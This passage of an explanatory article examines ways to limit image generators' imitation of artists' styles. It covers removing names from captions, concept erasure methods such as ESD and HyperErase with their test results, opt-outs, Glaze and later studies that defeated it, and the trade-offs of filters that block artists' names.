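Removing names from captions is less drastic. The generator still learns from Rutkowski's paintings, but the captions no longer connect them with the words "Greg Rutkowski". A developer can do this by deleting names or by having another model write new captions. This takes computing time, and it also removes the names of dead artists and of living artists who are happy to have their names used. Removing names from captions may be one reason why they have little effect in some newer open models.

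When an artist's name has less effect in a new model, outsiders can easily mistake the reason, as they did with Stable Diffusion 2. After Stability AI released it in November 2022, users complained that names such as Rutkowski's no longer worked as well, and many assumed the company had removed the artists' pictures from the training data. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, said it had not filtered out artists. But the company had replaced the first version's text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, with OpenCLIP, which was trained on different pictures and captions and probably had weaker associations with many artists' names.

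Names still worked. Van Gogh's, for example, produced elements of his style. But Verma and colleagues' estimates suggest that an artist needed more training images than before for their name to have this effect. The change therefore mattered most for people with fewer pictures in the training data.

### Erasing a name from a finished model

Concept erasure alters a trained model so that a particular word or name loses its effect. It takes much less computation than retraining, and it can work in a model that people download.

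One widely used method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which dates from 2023. It relies on the noise estimates that a diffusion model makes with and without a prompt. For an artist's name c, ESD trains a copy of the model to produce this new estimate:

target(z, c) = ε(z) − η [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

As in the guidance formula, ε(z, c) and ε(z) are the original model's estimates for the noisy image z with and without the prompt. The new symbol, η, is the strength of the erasure.

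The part in square brackets is the change that the name makes, and ESD reverses it. Suppose the original estimate for one number in the image is 0.30 without a prompt and 0.36 with "Mucha". If η is 1, the new target is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. Training then reduces the squared difference between the altered model's estimate and this target, until typing "Mucha" steers the picture away from his style.

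ESD makes the same changes for every prompt. HyperErase, published in September 2026, adds a second network that calculates a small set of changes for each prompt. If the prompt is unrelated to any erased concept, the changes should be close to zero. Sun and colleagues trained this network on the results of using ESD to erase 14 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: nudity, ten kinds of object, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci.

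They then used software to identify the artist in each generated image. The table shows how often the software ranked the erased artist first or in its top five. Lower numbers mean stronger erasure.

| Model | Van Gogh first | Van Gogh in top five | Picasso first | Picasso in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| ESD | 22% | 52% | 4% | 76% |
| HyperErase | 16% | 48% | 8% | 76% |

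Both methods weakened the two styles without removing them. Picasso was still among the software's top five guesses for about three-quarters of the images. The Leonardo test is almost useless, because the software never ranked him first even before the erasure.

Erasing several artists one after another caused a bigger problem. When the researchers trained HyperErase on Van Gogh first and then on the other 13 concepts, the later training undid the earlier erasure, and the software ranked him first for 84% of images. ESD kept his style out in the same test but made the generator's images much worse. The generator's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from about 18 to 118. This matters because artists would ask for removal at different times. A company could erase all the names together each time someone new asked, but the test covered only 14 concepts, while Midjourney's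 old list had 4,700 artists.

Erasure can also damage related styles. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, EraseBench, which found that with the methods it tested, erasing a target more thoroughly did more damage to similar concepts. Erasing Levitan's style, for example, might make the generator worse at imitating Shishkin's similar landscapes.

The HyperErase researchers did not test whether erasing one artist damages neighbouring styles. They measured only how well the artist was erased and the quality of 10,000 ordinary images. When they erased one of ten objects instead, images of the other nine were recognisable 62.8% of the time with HyperErase and 62.5% with ESD, but they gave no figure for the original model. On the newer FLUX.1-dev, they tested only the erasure of nudity.

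Anyone who can download a model can also train it further, so users may be able to restore what was erased from an open model. Someone built a generator to imitate Rutkowski after he asked Stability AI to remove his work. A company that keeps its model on its own computers has more control.

### Opt-outs and Glaze

Filters and erasure depend on the company. Opt-outs and Glaze give artists something they can do themselves, though both have serious limits.

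An opt-out is an instruction to developers not to train on a picture. Adobe's Content Authenticity app, for example, lets artists attach this preference to their work, as an Adobe vice president explained in Creative Bloq's *Adobe sets out its approach to AI art and copyrights for 2025*. The preference becomes part of the picture's Content Credentials, a record of who made it and how. Adobe combines signed data with an invisible watermark and a digital fingerprint, so the record is harder to lose when someone copies the file.

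An opt-out works only if developers look for it and respect it. It doesn't remove anything from models that have already learned from the picture, and it doesn't necessarily cover other people's photographs of the same painting. Artists also have to add it themselves. Opt-outs are even weaker for architects, because anyone can photograph a building and upload the photo without one.

Glaze tries to make training fail even if the developer ignores the artist's wishes. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, designed it mainly against fine-tuning, which by then required as few as 20 of an artist's pictures and less than 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The method has three steps:

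1. The software chooses a style very different from the artist's, such as an abstract style for a realistic painter.
2. It makes small changes to the picture so that an image generator's software represents it as if it had the other style, while keeping the visible difference below a set limit.
3. The artist posts the altered picture. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns the wrong style for that artist.

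The calculation looks for a set of pixel changes, δ, that makes this distance as small as possible:

distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x′)), with the visible change below p

Here x is the original picture, x′ is a version of it in the other style, and Φ is the part of the generator that turns a picture into numbers. A larger p gives stronger protection but makes the changes easier to see.

Glaze did very well in early tests. Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 people from the art world, and 92% of the artists found Glaze's changes small enough not to spoil their work. The researchers reported that at a low setting of p, which limits the size of those changes, Glaze disrupted more than 92% of imitations under normal conditions and more than 85% when the imitator took countermeasures. When an artist had protected only a quarter of their online pictures, 87.2% of the artists surveyed still rated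 the protection as successful.

Artists were good judges of whether an imitation matched someone's style, but the researchers had recruited them through professional groups that were campaigning against AI imitation. A client looking for a cheap illustration might also accept a picture that an artist would consider a failed copy.

Later tests were much less favourable. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools and found that simple, widely available image processing could defeat them. The researchers also pointed out that better versions of Glaze cannot help pictures people have already downloaded, because the artist cannot update the protection on those copies and anyone who has one can wait for a better way around it.

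Glaze may still discourage casual imitators or slow them down. It does not protect against a generator that learned an artist's style before the artist started using Glaze, so it does little for someone as widely copied as Rutkowski. A young illustrator with few pictures online has more to gain from it.

### When the style remains without the name

The main weakness of blocking names is that users can describe a style or upload an example of it. For example, OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT should refuse to imitate the style of Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive, but allow the style of Studio Ghibli, which he co-founded, even though most users would consider them the same style.

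Adobe also offers alternatives to using a name. Firefly's error message suggested adding an art style instead, and Adobe's 2026 guide explains how to upload a "style reference", a picture whose look the generator should follow. Adobe's guidelines restrict using other people's copyrighted pictures this way, but the software would have to recognise such a picture to enforce the rule.

In Frochte's tests, more than half of the images still matched Frans Hals when the prompt left out his name, so blocking the name would have prevented some but not most of the successful imitations. The *ArchiLense* results suggest that image generators can also reproduce some architects' styles without their names.

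Blocking names can still be worthwhile. Many casual users know Rutkowski's name but could not describe how he handles light, and some will give up after a refusal. Blocking his name should also reduce the number of public pages that pair it with pictures he didn't make, one of his main complaints. A block works better against false credit and cluttered search results than as protection for an artist's commissions, because a determined client can still ask for the style without using the name.

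No published study appears to have measured any of these benefits. A company could measure them by comparing what users ask for before and after it blocks a name, including how many switch to a description or an uploaded picture. Outside researchers cannot see those requests.

### What a ban on names also blocks

A simple filter blocks a listed name regardless of why someone typed it. A cartoonist might want to parody a famous living painter, and a teacher might want to show students how two architects would approach the same site. Both uses are very different from making a cheap substitute for an artist's work, but the filter would block all three. Adobe Stock allows some photographs and illustrations that refer to artists for editorial purposes, but makes no such exception for AI images.

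Blocking every artist's name also restricts styles that nobody has a right to control, including those of long-dead artists whom users often name, such as Alphonse Mucha. Users have reported that Firefly rejected the names of Picasso and Van Gogh. Picasso's work is still in copyright in many countries, but Van Gogh died in 1890 and his work is out of copyright.

Limiting the block to living artists avoids most of this problem, but someone has to keep the list accurate. In *review of Firefly*, the user thisisirrational (2025) complained that Firefly had refused the names of artists who had died long ago. Another user replied that one of the artists, Guido Borelli, was alive, and that it would be very hard to track every artist and the rights in their work. The names may not have caused the refusal, because the prompt also included words such as "children".

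A rule that covers only living artists would also stop protecting an artist's name at death, although the family's copyright in the pictures usually lasts for decades longer. A company could block names until the copyright expires, but that would treat a style as if it were covered by copyright, which it generally isn't.

Limits on names can also block the people with the best claim to use them. Some artists, such as Holly Herndon, want generators to respond to their names. A filter on Zaha Hadid's name would have stopped her former colleagues from using it in their prompts. A company could let artists and their firms approve particular users, but it would then need to check who has authority over each name.
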